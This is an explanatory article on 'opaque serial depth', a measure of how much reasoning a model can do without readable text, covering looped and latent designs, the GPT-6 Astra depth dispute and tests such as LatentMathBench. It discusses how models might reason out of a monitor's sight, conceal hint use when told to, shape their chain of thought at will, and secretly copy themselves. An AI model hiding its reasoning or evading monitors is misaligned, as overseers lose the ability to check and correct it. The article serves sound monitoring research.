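Here *f* is the function the network computes, *C* is any circuit of reasonable size that computes it, and *P* is any route through that circuit. The size limit rules out a giant table of answers to every possible input, which would be shallow no matter how much reasoning it replaced. *Opaque* serial depth measures only the routes between one point that people can read and the next.

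Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth, and the network's own program is one such circuit. The search for this bound starts at a readable point and works backwards through the operations that led to it, adding up their depths along each path until it reaches an earlier readable point. It keeps the largest total.

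### A network with a depth of nine

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the search with a tiny network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. The output does the same but keeps negative totals. All the units in a layer work at the same time, so the layer is as deep as one unit.

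| Part | Multiply | Add up | Replace negatives | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 (one input) | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 (four inputs) | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 (four inputs) | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | | | 9 |

If each hidden layer had 1,024 units, adding up would take ten rounds instead of two, and the total depth would be 25. The number of connections between the hidden layers would rise from 16 to more than a million, but the depth would increase less than threefold.

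### Bounds for Gemma 3

Brown-Cohen and colleagues applied the same method to real language models, Google's open-weight Gemma 3 family, and treated every token as a readable point. They did the calculation both by hand, starting from an AI model's first draft, and with a program they have released publicly.

| Model | Layers | Bound by hand | Bound from the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
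| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

Opaque serial depth barely increases with the length of the text. In the smallest model, 22 of the 26 layers attend to only the last 512 tokens, so only the other four get deeper as the text grows. The model's depth is 4,370 + 8 log₂ *T*, where *T* is the number of tokens, so doubling the text adds eight operations. At the model's maximum of 32,768 tokens, the depth is 4,490.

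The program takes a few seconds, whereas checking a new design by hand can take several hours. Its bounds are about 28% higher than those worked out by hand because it follows the code as written and misses shortcuts. This error is modest, but it can be larger on other designs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used the program on a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. They got a depth of 4,096 and concluded that such models are probably shallower than ordinary ones. The comparison is weak because they measured a 28-layer model on 512 tokens, but measured the 12B Gemma model, which has 48 layers, on 128,000.

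In the later paper *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, by contrast, the program gives 21,235 for the mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 and 13,750 for a larger ordinary version. Much of the extra depth comes from sorting the tokens into batches for the different experts and then restoring their order. These operations save time and add nothing to the reasoning, but the program still counts them. Unadjusted figures from the program can therefore rank two models in the wrong order.

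### From transformers to opaque memory

A model's depth depends mainly on what it can pass from one token to the next without writing it down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out how depth grows in several kinds of design. The table applies their results to a 100-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens or, in the latent case, takes 10,000 unread steps. It gives the number of layers (or recurrent steps) on the longest unread route. Each layer or step contains many operations.

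| Design | How unread results travel | Longest unread route |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | only upwards through the layers | 100 |
| Recurrent network | upwards, and along from token to token | 100 + 10,000 = 10,100 |
| Latent reasoning | from the top layer back to the bottom, at every step | 100 × 10,000 = 1,000,000 |
| Opaque memory | through stored numbers that last from job to job | no fixed limit |

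A transformer uses internal results from earlier tokens, but each layer takes them from the layer below, so every move along the text is also a move up. After 100 moves the route reaches the top and can continue only through a token. A recurrent layer also passes its state to the same layer at the next token, so the longest route can go up and across, like a staircase, as a diagram by japhba shows.

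Latent reasoning replaces written text with the network's internal numbers. COCONUT, a 2024 method from Meta, feeds the model's final internal state back into the first layer in place of a token. Each such step adds the depth of a whole forward pass to the opaque serial depth. Opaque memory could be worse, because the model may retrieve a stored result, work on it unseen and store it again any number of times.

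Some designs that look recurrent are much shallower than the table suggests. Mamba usually runs one token at a time and carries a hidden state forward, but the same calculation can be done largely in parallel. Because the definition uses the shallowest circuit, Sheffield and colleagues rate Mamba as only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer. The same reasoning applies to the recurrent layers in Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, although the increase over a transformer is somewhat larger.

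### Redwood's rules for readable text

Each of these figures depends on which points count as readable. To decide whether a point is readable, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what appears there. They also suggested looking at what training rewarded the model for putting there, since a model that learned from human writing should use words roughly as people do.

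Redwood Research turned the second idea into a set of rules. First, the model must have learned to produce the output by imitating material that people can understand. This can include ordinary text, code, images, audio, and text written by other models that meet the rules. Second, the developer can't add new kinds of output later. This excludes COCONUT's internal states and a method that gives the model extra tokens with no assigned meaning and lets it work out how to use them.

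The third rule is that the developer must not retrain the model to treat its words as a code for something else. Without this rule, a developer could train one translator to turn each internal state of a latent reasoning model into a long passage of English, and another to turn the passage back into the state. The system would appear to reason in text, but the English would only encode its internal states.

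Redwood adds a safeguard to stop backpropagation from passing through the tokens. Backpropagation is the standard training method, which works back through a network and adjusts each part to reduce the final error. If it could pass through the tokens, training could turn them into whatever signal was most useful to the next pass, regardless of what the words mean to people.

Under these rules, an agent's depth stays equal to that of a single forward pass even if it writes notes to itself, summarises its own earlier work or exchanges written messages with other agents. The people and outside software it deals with don't count as part of the system.

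Google's and Redwood's researchers still disagree about what counts as readable in some designs. One method feeds the model a weighted blend of several likely tokens instead of a single token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the blend as readable because it consists of ordinary tokens and the method doesn't change the training. Redwood counts it as opaque because the model's original training included no such blends and they correspond to nothing in human language. Over 1,000 steps, the two views give depths that differ by a factor of 1,000.

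They also disagree about DiffusionGemma, the model whose two bounds differ by a factor of about 26. Google's researchers removed everything that passed between its rounds except tokens with a probability of at least 3%. The model performed as well as before, and most of the remaining tokens were guesses at the final text. This is good evidence that people can read most of what passes between rounds in this model, but it still has a high depth under Redwood's rules. Sheffield and colleagues expect such methods to work less well on larger models.

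### Putting numbers into the formula

Redwood also counts operations differently. A gate can be any function of two 32-bit numbers that produces another 32-bit number, and a circuit can have at most 10²⁶ gates. For an ordinary transformer, this gives approximately

$$D \approx L\,(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17)$$

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the width (how many numbers represent each token inside the model) and *S* is the length of the text in tokens. The half-brackets mean rounding up.

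For example, a model might have 100 layers, a width of 16,384 and a text of 2²⁰ tokens (about a million). The base-2 logarithms of the width and text length are 14 and 20, so each layer has a depth of 56 + 20 + 17 = 93, and the whole model has a depth of 9,300. The table shows the effect of changing the design.

| Design | Calculation | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, any amount of written reasoning | 100 × 93 | 9,300 |
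| Width doubled | 100 × 97 | 9,700 |
| All layers run four times per token | 4 × 9,300 | 37,200 |
| 1,000 steps of latent reasoning | 1,000 × 9,300 | 9,300,000 |

The third row is a looped model, which runs some or all of its layers several times before it produces a token. As Raschka points out, looping doesn't in itself suppress the visible chain of thought. It adds hidden computation before the next token, as extra layers would. (Some looped designs also share stored results between loops, which might let depth grow with the length of the text.)

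Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that reasons in text and has a depth above 17,000. Across open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters, so a model needs 16 times as many active parameters to be twice as deep. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, they expect depth to rise by about 22% a year. At that rate, going from one loop to four is equivalent to nearly seven years of growth, and taking 1,000 latent steps is equivalent to more than 30 years.

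Looping also makes the limit harder to enforce because the operator may be able to change the number of loops later, unlike the number of layers. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* describes a research model called Huginn that used 32 loops on average in training and ran with up to 64 afterwards. Larger looped models have used fewer, four in one case and two in another, according to a summary that the article's author asked an AI model to write. More loops may therefore not be worth the extra computation at scale, but nobody has published a direct test on a leading model. Sheffield and colleagues recommend tracking the greatest depth a system uses in practice, and also see value in knowing how far its operator could easily raise it.

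### What counts as one operation

A depth figure is hard to interpret without knowing what was counted as an operation. For the smallest Gemma 3 model, Redwood's bound is 1,954, while Google calculated 4,490 by hand and 5,728 with a program, and none of these figures is a mistake.

Most of the difference comes from how operations are counted. For one of the model's ordinary layers, Google's hand count is 169 operations and Redwood's is 73. Google includes four normalisations of 17 operations each, as if everything else had to wait for them. Redwood treats most of this work as running in parallel with other calculations. Redwood also defines gates more broadly, so one gate can cover several small operations. Even the tiny network with a depth of nine counts as a single gate, because it takes in one number and produces one.

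Fabien Roger's *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts* uses a much coarser unit for its threshold. Roger counts a system as having "text bottlenecks" if every path of more than 100,000 serial operations passes through readable words. He counts only heavy operations, such as multiplying by a large weight matrix, and a standard transformer layer has four of these. One forward pass of GPT-3, which has 96 layers, therefore takes about 400 operations.

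Redwood's formula gives GPT-3 a depth of about 8,000. The model has a width of 12,288 and reads up to 2,048 tokens, so each layer counts for 56 + 11 + 17 = 84 operations, and 96 layers come to 8,064. By Roger's count, GPT-3 could run 250 passes without any readable text before reaching the threshold of 100,000. Applying Redwood's formula to the same threshold would allow only 12. To allow 250 passes, the threshold in Redwood's units would have to be about two million.

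The choice of unit also changes comparisons with people. Roger notes that if a neuron takes a millisecond to respond, a brain could do 100,000 serial operations in 100 seconds. At that rate, a pass of GPT-3 would correspond to 0.4 seconds of human thought by Roger's count and eight seconds by Redwood's. Neither figure can be relied on as a measure of human time, because a neuron firing and a large matrix multiplication are very different operations.

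Sheffield and colleagues suggest that a developer with a secret design should report its depth as a multiple of a public model's depth, using the same method and amount of effort for both. Most differences in counting would then cancel out. OpenAI also used a ratio in its statement about Astra, but the comparison was to GPT-4, whose design is secret.

### Reasoning that depth doesn't count

Depth depends little on width. Doubling the width of the 100-layer model adds about 4% to its depth, although many of its weight matrices become four times as large. But extra parallel work can matter even when depth stays the same. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that filler tokens let a transformer with a fixed number of layers solve problems that it otherwise couldn't.

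There are also good reasons to concentrate on serial work. *Let Me Think!* (2025) describes a task, based on finding connections in a network of points, in which it takes a very large number of parallel chains of thought to make up for slightly shortening the chain. Nobody has shown that planning to deceive an overseer is like this, but if it is, width would be a poor substitute for depth.

Sheffield and colleagues accept that depth misses one worrying use of parallel computing. A thousand agents that exchange internal numbers could have about the same depth as a single latent reasoner but do far more unseen thinking. For this case, they propose also measuring the total computing done by any group of models linked by something other than readable text.

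Like a token cap, opaque serial depth does not measure how much reasoning a model has learned to do in each pass. That amount has probably been growing for years. The no-CoT time horizon of leading models has doubled about once a year since 2019, while the depth of open models has changed little in recent years. The comparison is imperfect because the depth of most leading models is secret, but depth alone would be a poor explanation for such rapid growth.

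Extra layers seem to lengthen the no-CoT horizon. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reports that, across open-weight models, a 1.3-fold increase in layers went with a doubling of the horizon. If that relationship held exactly, doubling the layers would multiply the horizon by about six. The researchers have little confidence in the exact figure, partly because models with more layers also differ in other ways. Running the same layers again would probably help less than adding new ones.

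A more obvious gap is that the measure counts garbled text as readable, which Redwood accepted so that developers could determine the number before training. Suppose the 100-layer model's chain of thought has turned into gibberish during training, and the model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning. Its official depth is still 9,300 operations, but if people can't read any of those tokens, the real distance between readable points is 186 million operations.

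Redwood had a second reason for leaving legibility out of the definition. If the rules required clear English, developers would have a reason to train the chain of thought to look clear, and the model might learn to write tidy text that didn't match its reasoning. These reasons are fair, but because the definition omits legibility, a depth figure needs a separate check of whether people can follow the text. One option is to reword the chain of thought and see whether the model still performs as well. If performance drops, the model may have been relying on something other than the ordinary meaning of the words, though rewording can also remove harmless cues that help it.

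### DeepSeek's cheap operations

The measure can also overstate a model's depth. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, each of the 61 layers runs two procedures that repeatedly rescale a small table of numbers. Each procedure has a depth of about 100, so together they add about 12,200 (2 × 100 × 61) to the total. But each procedure works on only 16 numbers and contains nothing learned in training, so it couldn't hold a hidden plan.

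Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition. Without the rescaling, the longest remaining route is 25% shorter. They suggest that developers could argue for exceptions in such cases, or that a better measure could give more weight to routes that involve more computing. Larger gates would also help, since the whole procedure would count as one operation if a gate could take in all 16 numbers. But small learned parts of the network could then also fit inside a single gate, so other rules would have to change too.

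An exception is easy to justify for DeepSeek because the design is public and the procedure is simple, but it is harder to justify for Kimi K3. Sheffield and colleagues think Kimi K3's extra depth is a real concern, though less of one than the same depth from ordinary layers, and they have no formula for how much less.

### Irving's objection

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving doubts that bounds of this size achieve much. In remarks reproduced in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, he imagines a company arguing that its looped model still produces a token every so often, so the shallow circuit in between must be safe. The circuit complexity specialists he consulted agreed that a depth limit rules out much only if it is very low. Irving calls a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". The article takes this to mean hundreds of layers, since existing models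 already have far more than a few hundred operations.

The mathematics supports Irving, because the theorems about shallow circuits concern depths that stay fixed, or grow only with the logarithm of the input length, as problems grow without limit. For a million tokens that logarithm is about 20, while the 100-layer model has a depth of 9,300. The theorems therefore don't settle what that model can do on a task of practical size.

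*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) examines how long an input a transformer of a given depth can handle. Under standard assumptions, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can keep track of a changing situation, or follow a chain of linked facts, over texts of unlimited length. But the paper notes that real models do both on short texts, and explains how their depth makes this possible. A plan to mislead an overseer might well be short enough for a model's depth to handle.

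Sheffield and colleagues argue that serious plots, such as secretly setting up an unauthorised copy of the model inside a company, probably need a lot of serial thought, and they say they are "hoping" that many harmful actions are hard without it. That is a reasonable guess, but it gives no threshold, and they don't claim that a depth of 9,300 makes a model safe. Irving's objection therefore defeats any claim that a model is safe just because its depth is below some figure in the thousands.

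### A measure for use before training

The case for measuring depth anyway is that a developer can act on the measurement before training a model. No one can measure a no-CoT horizon until the model is trained, and by then the developer has paid for the training and has a strong incentive to use the model.

Scores on ability tests also depend on how much effort the testers make, and there is no agreed amount. Too little effort gives a score that is too low, but heavy training on similar questions may teach the model new skills. Calculating depth takes some judgement too, but two people who use the same rules on an ordinary transformer should get similar answers.

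Suppose a developer is choosing between the 100-layer model, a 50-layer model that runs its layers four times, and a 100-layer model that takes 1,000 latent steps. Redwood's formula gives serial depths of 9,300, 18,600 and 9.3 million. A twofold or threefold difference in how operations are counted doesn't matter for the third design, which is a thousand times as deep as the first. It could matter for the second, which is only twice as deep and whose loops may add less reasoning than new layers would because they reuse the same weights. If unseen reasoning is the concern, the measure gives the developer a strong reason to avoid the latent design but only a weak one to prefer the first design to the second.

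## The dispute over the depth of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is the only leading commercial model whose developer has publicly stated anything like a step size. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave a single ratio in reply to a news report about the model's design. Outsiders tried to test the ratio by questioning the model. In November, OpenAI published research on why its models write down less of their reasoning than they used to.

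### The report and the reply

A few days before the release, the technology publication The Information reported that Astra was a looped model. According to the summary in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, the report compared the design to Huginn, a research model that ran with up to 64 loops, and said OpenAI was limiting the loops to keep the chain of thought legible. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*, writes that the loops cover only part of the network.

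Pachocki replied on X that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". (A computation graph shows which operations depend on which.) He blamed "confused reporting" and said he wanted to prevent a race towards models that nobody can monitor. He also wrote that monitoring the chain of thought was fragile and getting harder, for reasons that didn't depend on architecture. Pachocki had co-authored the 2025 paper by Korbak, Balesni and colleagues. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out that the paper asked developers to evaluate and report monitorability.

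It is still unclear whether OpenAI denied using loops at all. Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, writes that the company disputes The Information's reporting. According to Mills, OpenAI says Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was unintended. Kahn treats the loops as fact and reports that OpenAI's researchers said they had limited them. Pachocki's statement fits both accounts because it gives a depth without saying how the model reaches it.

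| Question | The Information's report | OpenAI's statements | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Astra loop? | yes, to a limited extent | reporting "confused" | which layers, and how many loops |
| How deep is it? | no figure | within a factor of two of GPT-4 | either model's depth, and the unit |
| Could OpenAI raise the depth later? | no figure | not covered by the ratio | the highest workable number of loops |
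| Do loops share stored data? | not known | the ratio appears to exclude it | how the model stores the data |

Some of the alarm came from a misunderstanding. Kahn writes that a looped model's only readable output is its final answer, but that describes a model that does all its reasoning in latent steps. Looping alone doesn't remove the chain of thought. Several of the safety researchers Kahn contacted had a better reason to worry. They expected other companies to copy the technique and take it further, though they didn't think the loops necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

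### What a factor of two allows

The blog Astral Codex Ten explains Pachocki's defence with a model that has four layers and runs the middle two three times. The data goes through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, so the model is eight layers deep. In general, if *F* layers run once and *R* layers run *T* times, the depth in layers is

$$L_{\text{eff}} = F + TR$$

The depth in this example is 2 + 3 × 2 = 8. Raschka gives a real example, the small open model Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice for a depth of 44. Someone worried about unseen serial reasoning should care about the total depth of 44, whether it comes from repeated layers or separate ones. Developers have been adding ordinary layers for years, and safety researchers have not objected.

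That defence is fair, but the ratio allows a wide range of designs. GPT-4's depth is secret, and Astral Codex Ten's figure of 120 layers is only a guess. If it is right, Astra's depth could be anywhere from 60 to 240 layers. A depth of 240 could mean 240 layers that run once or 60 that run four times. At 93 operations per layer, as in the earlier example of a 100-layer model, the range would be 5,580 to 22,320 operations. The upper end is deeper than any open text-reasoning model that Sheffield and colleagues found. If Pachocki's "present" models include GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra could be four times as deep as Sol, since Sol could have half GPT-4's depth and Astra twice.

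Researchers also disagree about how much a factor of two matters. Across open-weight models, 1.3 times as many layers went with a doubled no-CoT time horizon, which suggests that a factor of two matters a lot. However, Joey Yudelson estimated from no-CoT horizons that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its success at avoiding detection in one set of sabotage tests. Both figures are rough and concern additional layers, not loops.

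### Greenblatt's dial

Ryan Greenblatt, whose work Ward and colleagues extended in their no-CoT research, welcomed the disclosure but noted that it would also be true of a model with a "dial" that OpenAI had set low for now. He asked whether OpenAI could easily run Astra at a much greater depth, with at most a tiny amount of fine-tuning, and get correspondingly better performance. He also asked whether Astra's unseen reasoning had jumped by more than the trend, and whether the design made it natural to increase depth massively in a future training run. He would be much less concerned if Astra had only a few loops and adding more wouldn't help much.

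The best reason to treat a looped model differently from an ordinary one of the same depth is that its number of loops can be changed after training. A developer can train it with few loops, then try running it with more. Making an ordinary model deeper means adding layers, which makes training slower and more expensive.

Open models suggest that deepening a model by running more loops is possible but not always worthwhile. The AI-written summary of research in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites experiments in which plain looped models got worse between three and six loops and collapsed at nine, although a more stable version trained with up to 12. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) varied the number of loops in ByteDance's Ouro models, which normally run four. Running eight loops doubles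 the larger model's depth from 192 layers to 384. On most tasks, the models performed about as well with six or eight loops as with four, so the extra depth used more computing for little gain.

Extra loops did affect what the models wrote on some tasks. Wang and colleagues gave the models hints and checked whether the chain of thought revealed their use, including when the prompt contained an instruction to conceal it. With that instruction, going from four loops to eight lowered the smaller Ouro model's monitorability score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic problems, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions, and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering questions. The score did not clearly decline on the other five tasks, and looped models were not systematically less monitorable than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

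The Ouro models are much smaller than Astra, and the logic test had only 50 problems. But going from four loops to eight doubles the depth, the same factor that Pachocki offered as reassurance. Doubling the depth can evidently make a large difference on some tasks and none on others.

Greenblatt asked whether there had been a jump in unseen reasoning, and the answer is now fairly clearly yes. AISI estimated that Astra's no-CoT horizon on competition mathematics was more than eight times Sol's, though some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. OpenAI has not said whether it could easily raise Astra's depth.

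### When loops share stored results

A critic argued in an online forum that a limit on the number of loops per token might not limit depth at all. The argument depends on how a looped model stores the data that attention uses.

When a transformer processes a token, each layer saves numbers that only that layer can look up at later tokens, so results in an ordinary model return to the lower layers only through written tokens. A looped model can keep this property by saving a separate set of numbers for each loop. But that takes a lot of memory, and Huginn's developers described a scheme that uses less, with a fixed number of storage slots that the loops reuse in rotation.

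Suppose a model runs ten loops per token and has five slots. Loops 1 to 5 fill the slots, then loop 6 overwrites what loop 1 saved, loop 7 overwrites what loop 2 saved, and so on. When the model starts on the next token, its first loop looks in the first slot and finds a result from loop 6 of the previous token. It can work on that result for another five loops and save it where the next token's first loop will find it. Each new token therefore adds five loops to the longest unread route. For *n* tokens, the route has

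$$5(n - 1) + 10$$

loops, compared with ten if every loop has its own slot.

| Tokens written | Separate slot for each loop | Five shared slots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 505 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 50,005 |

The model still has to write tokens to get more loops, but its reasoning doesn't have to pass through the words. The argument is correct about this design, and Huginn's developers noted that sharing slots makes the computation deeper than the number of loops. The argument also undermines the general claim that results can return to the lower layers only through text. It doesn't settle whether a model would learn to use such a long route.

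There is no direct evidence that Astra shares slots. A commenter replied to the critic that Pachocki's ratio and other OpenAI statements seemed to rule out this kind of recurrence, and would be close to lies if Astra used it. The commenter is right about the ratio on the natural reading of "depth of the computation graph", because with shared slots the graph for a long answer would be thousands of times as deep as GPT-4's, rather than twice as deep. The ratio would fit such a design only if OpenAI had counted the depth for one token and ignored everything looked up for that token.

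A commenter on *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* added that models with a fixed number of loops normally have separate storage for each loop, and that sharing storage is mainly a problem for models whose number of loops varies. If Astra has a small, fixed number of loops, as that article's author guesses, there would be less reason for them to share storage. OpenAI could settle the matter by saying that its ratio covers a whole generated answer.

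### Chains of facts

Rohan Subramani's test used questions that link several facts. Some questions were versions of the earlier one about an airport, an inventor's surname and a chemical element. Subramani varied how much the model had to work out before identifying the airport's city.

| How the question identifies the city | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% | 20 |
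| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The same, but on the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% | 20 |

Astra's accuracy falls as the chain gets longer, as one would expect if it were following the links. With 50 attempts, the drop from 70% to 62% could easily be chance, but the drop to 20% is much larger. Astra was at least as accurate as Sol on all 24 prompts. Both failed completely at decoding a message from a single example of the cipher.

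Subramani became more inclined to think that loops are especially good for this kind of reasoning, even at a modest total depth. A model's lower layers retrieve many of its remembered facts. If an ordinary model works out the river too late, it has already passed the layers that could have supplied the capital. A looped model runs those layers again, and can carry back to them much more information than one written token holds.

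The explanation is plausible, and it fits the earlier evidence that models often retrieve a fact in too late a layer to use it. But Astra's results would look the same if it had more ordinary layers, or if better training had taught it to retrieve the same facts at several depths. Subramani compared only two models and knew neither one's architecture. He finds OpenAI's explanation, that Astra is simply more intelligent, unsatisfying because there must be a specific mechanism. He is right that there must be one, but it could be what the layers have learned rather than how many times they run.

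### LatentMathBench

The critic who raised the problem of shared slots also built a test, LatentMathBench, to look for long unseen calculations. A program generates random chains of simple arithmetic. One chain starts with *a* = 8, *b* = 9, *c* = 2 and *d* = 3. Its first step subtracts *d* from *b*, making *b* 6. The next sets *d* to *a* + 1, or 9, and the third subtracts *c* from *b*, leaving 4. After many such lines, the model must give the final value of one variable as a single number. The prompt includes a few words after each line, with no result filled in, to give the model somewhere to do the calculation as it reads.

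The test used Subramani's instructions telling the model not to write out its reasoning, and would have thrown out any answer for which OpenAI's interface reported reasoning tokens, but Astra never used any. Its horizon, the length at which it still got half the answers right, was about four times that of the next best OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and seven times that of GPT-4. Attempts to run the test on Anthropic's Fable models failed because Anthropic blocked the requests.

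Some of Astra's lead came from shortcuts. On some long chains with only one variable, Astra could predict the result statistically without doing every step. Whole-number division makes this easier because it often leaves only a few possible answers. For instance, dividing any number from 0 to 20 by 7 gives 0, 1 or 2.

The critic therefore wrote one version that only swaps values and another that uses only addition, subtraction and exclusive or, an operation on binary digits. These operations can produce any value, which defeats the most obvious shortcuts. Every model scored lower, but Astra's horizon was still about three times that of the others.

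A threefold lead doesn't mean three times the depth. Suppose a model makes a mistake on a fraction *e* of the steps, independently each time. It gets half of its answers right at a length of

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1 - e)}$$

With a 2% error rate per step, a model has a 50% chance of completing about 34 steps without an error. Cutting the error rate to 0.5% raises this to about 138 steps, four times as many, with no change in depth, provided the depth was already enough for the longer chain. Fewer arithmetic errors could therefore explain the whole difference between Astra and Sol.

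A long list of swaps also doesn't need a long sequence of operations. A network can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, so it could work out the effect of 64 swaps in six rounds. The version with addition and exclusive-or is a better test of serial work, but it still can't distinguish loops from extra layers or better training.

Shared slots would in principle let a model follow a chain of any length, since every extra line of text would add depth. Astra's accuracy falls as chains get longer, but this doesn't rule out shared slots, because small errors would build up in a model that had them too. The result does support the critic's more modest conclusion that the depth OpenAI reported is a poor guide to how much serial reasoning a model can do without writing.

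The two tests also differ in when the model can start reasoning. In LatentMathBench, the first calculation comes first in the text, so the model can work through the chain as it reads. In Subramani's questions, the starting fact comes near the end, so the model can't work through most of the links until it gets there. This difference probably explains why a model can follow many lines of arithmetic but only four or five linked facts. It also means neither count is a general limit on Astra's unseen reasoning.

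### OpenAI's tests of Astra

OpenAI's system card, published on the day of the release, confirmed part of what outsiders found. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well a monitor could detect Astra's behaviour from its chain of thought, and that Astra could do far more tasks without one. Most of the decrease came from Astra's chains being shorter, and more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared Astra and Sol on chains of similar length, the gap mostly closed for longer chains, though it remained in a few tests.

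Astra was also much better at controlling how its reasoning looked when a user asked it to, for example by writing only in lower-case letters. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. This ability worries researchers because a chain of thought is less reliable evidence for a monitor if the model can shape it at will.

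OpenAI was "quite confident" that changes in architecture hadn't caused this greater control. It had found that control increased especially during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. But its claim about architecture applied only to control, not to Astra's ability to solve problems without writing. The two rose together but may have had different causes, so someone could accept everything OpenAI wrote about control and still suspect that loops had increased the amount of reasoning Astra does in a single step.

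### The November study

OpenAI returned to the causes on 10 November, in a study by a team that included Pachocki. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) examines the effects of a model's initial training on text, its architecture, reinforcement learning, and training data written by other models. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the study covered OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

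The team measured monitorability indirectly, through what a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control one. Reinforcement learning and data written by models could increase this control. Ability without a chain of thought improved with "some architectural changes" and with lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so a model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of eight.

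The study therefore partly supports both sides of the September dispute. Pachocki had said that monitoring was getting harder for reasons that didn't depend on architecture, and perplexity, reinforcement learning and training data are such reasons. But OpenAI now also accepted that architecture can increase how much a model does without writing. It didn't say in its summary of the results which changes had this effect or how much of Astra's improvement they explain.

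OpenAI calls both of the study's measures imperfect, but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they become more intelligent. Inc. Russia reports that in some tests, models with more control over their chain of thought were no better at avoiding monitors.

OpenAI also published the perplexity of its models in November. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi reads the figures as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then a large improvement between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. That timing fits the explanation that better initial training, rather than loops, let Astra do more without writing out its reasoning. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without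 a chain of thought, and calls on all leading companies to publish the relationship for their own models.

However, the effects of perplexity and architecture are hard to separate, because developers choose architectures partly to lower perplexity. During the Astra dispute, a commenter cited an estimate that running a block of layers twice can be equivalent to having about 1.38 times as many parameters. If loops helped Astra predict text better, an analysis that attributes the extra unseen reasoning to lower perplexity would be indirectly attributing it to the loops. To separate the two, researchers would have to compare looped and ordinary models with the same perplexity and similar training.

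In September, Pachocki promised to share more details of Astra's architecture, but on 5 December draganover still described the model as "reportedly" looped. On 2 December, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening in its pre-release tests of models.

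## Context limits and tool restrictions in working agents

A customer can't change how deep GPT-6 Astra is, but can decide how much text the model reads at once and which tools it may use. Each setting takes a line or two of configuration, and ordinary software can enforce it without any information about the network. Neither setting restricts the reasoning between what a model reads and what it does, though both are tempting as step limits because they are so easy to configure and enforce.

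A context limit caps the text a model can take into account in one call, including the text it writes, so it also works as a loose token cap. In a window of 175,000 tokens, the forty-page supply contract takes up about 25,000, which leaves 150,000 for reasoning and the answer. The limit doesn't cover what the model learned in training, so a model that reads only a one-sentence statement of a famous open problem in mathematics can still draw on everything it learned about the field.

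### A game longer than the window

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that ARC Prize, a nonprofit, uses to test AI systems. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so a player who forgets a rule and has to rediscover it loses points.

Each ARC-AGI-3 screen is a grid of up to 64 by 64 cells, or 4,096 characters of text. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that in July the official harness dropped the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters, enough for about 42 full screens. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* includes notes that the model wrote at frame 708 of one game. If a harness sent every frame in full, those 708 frames would take up more than 16 times the July limit.

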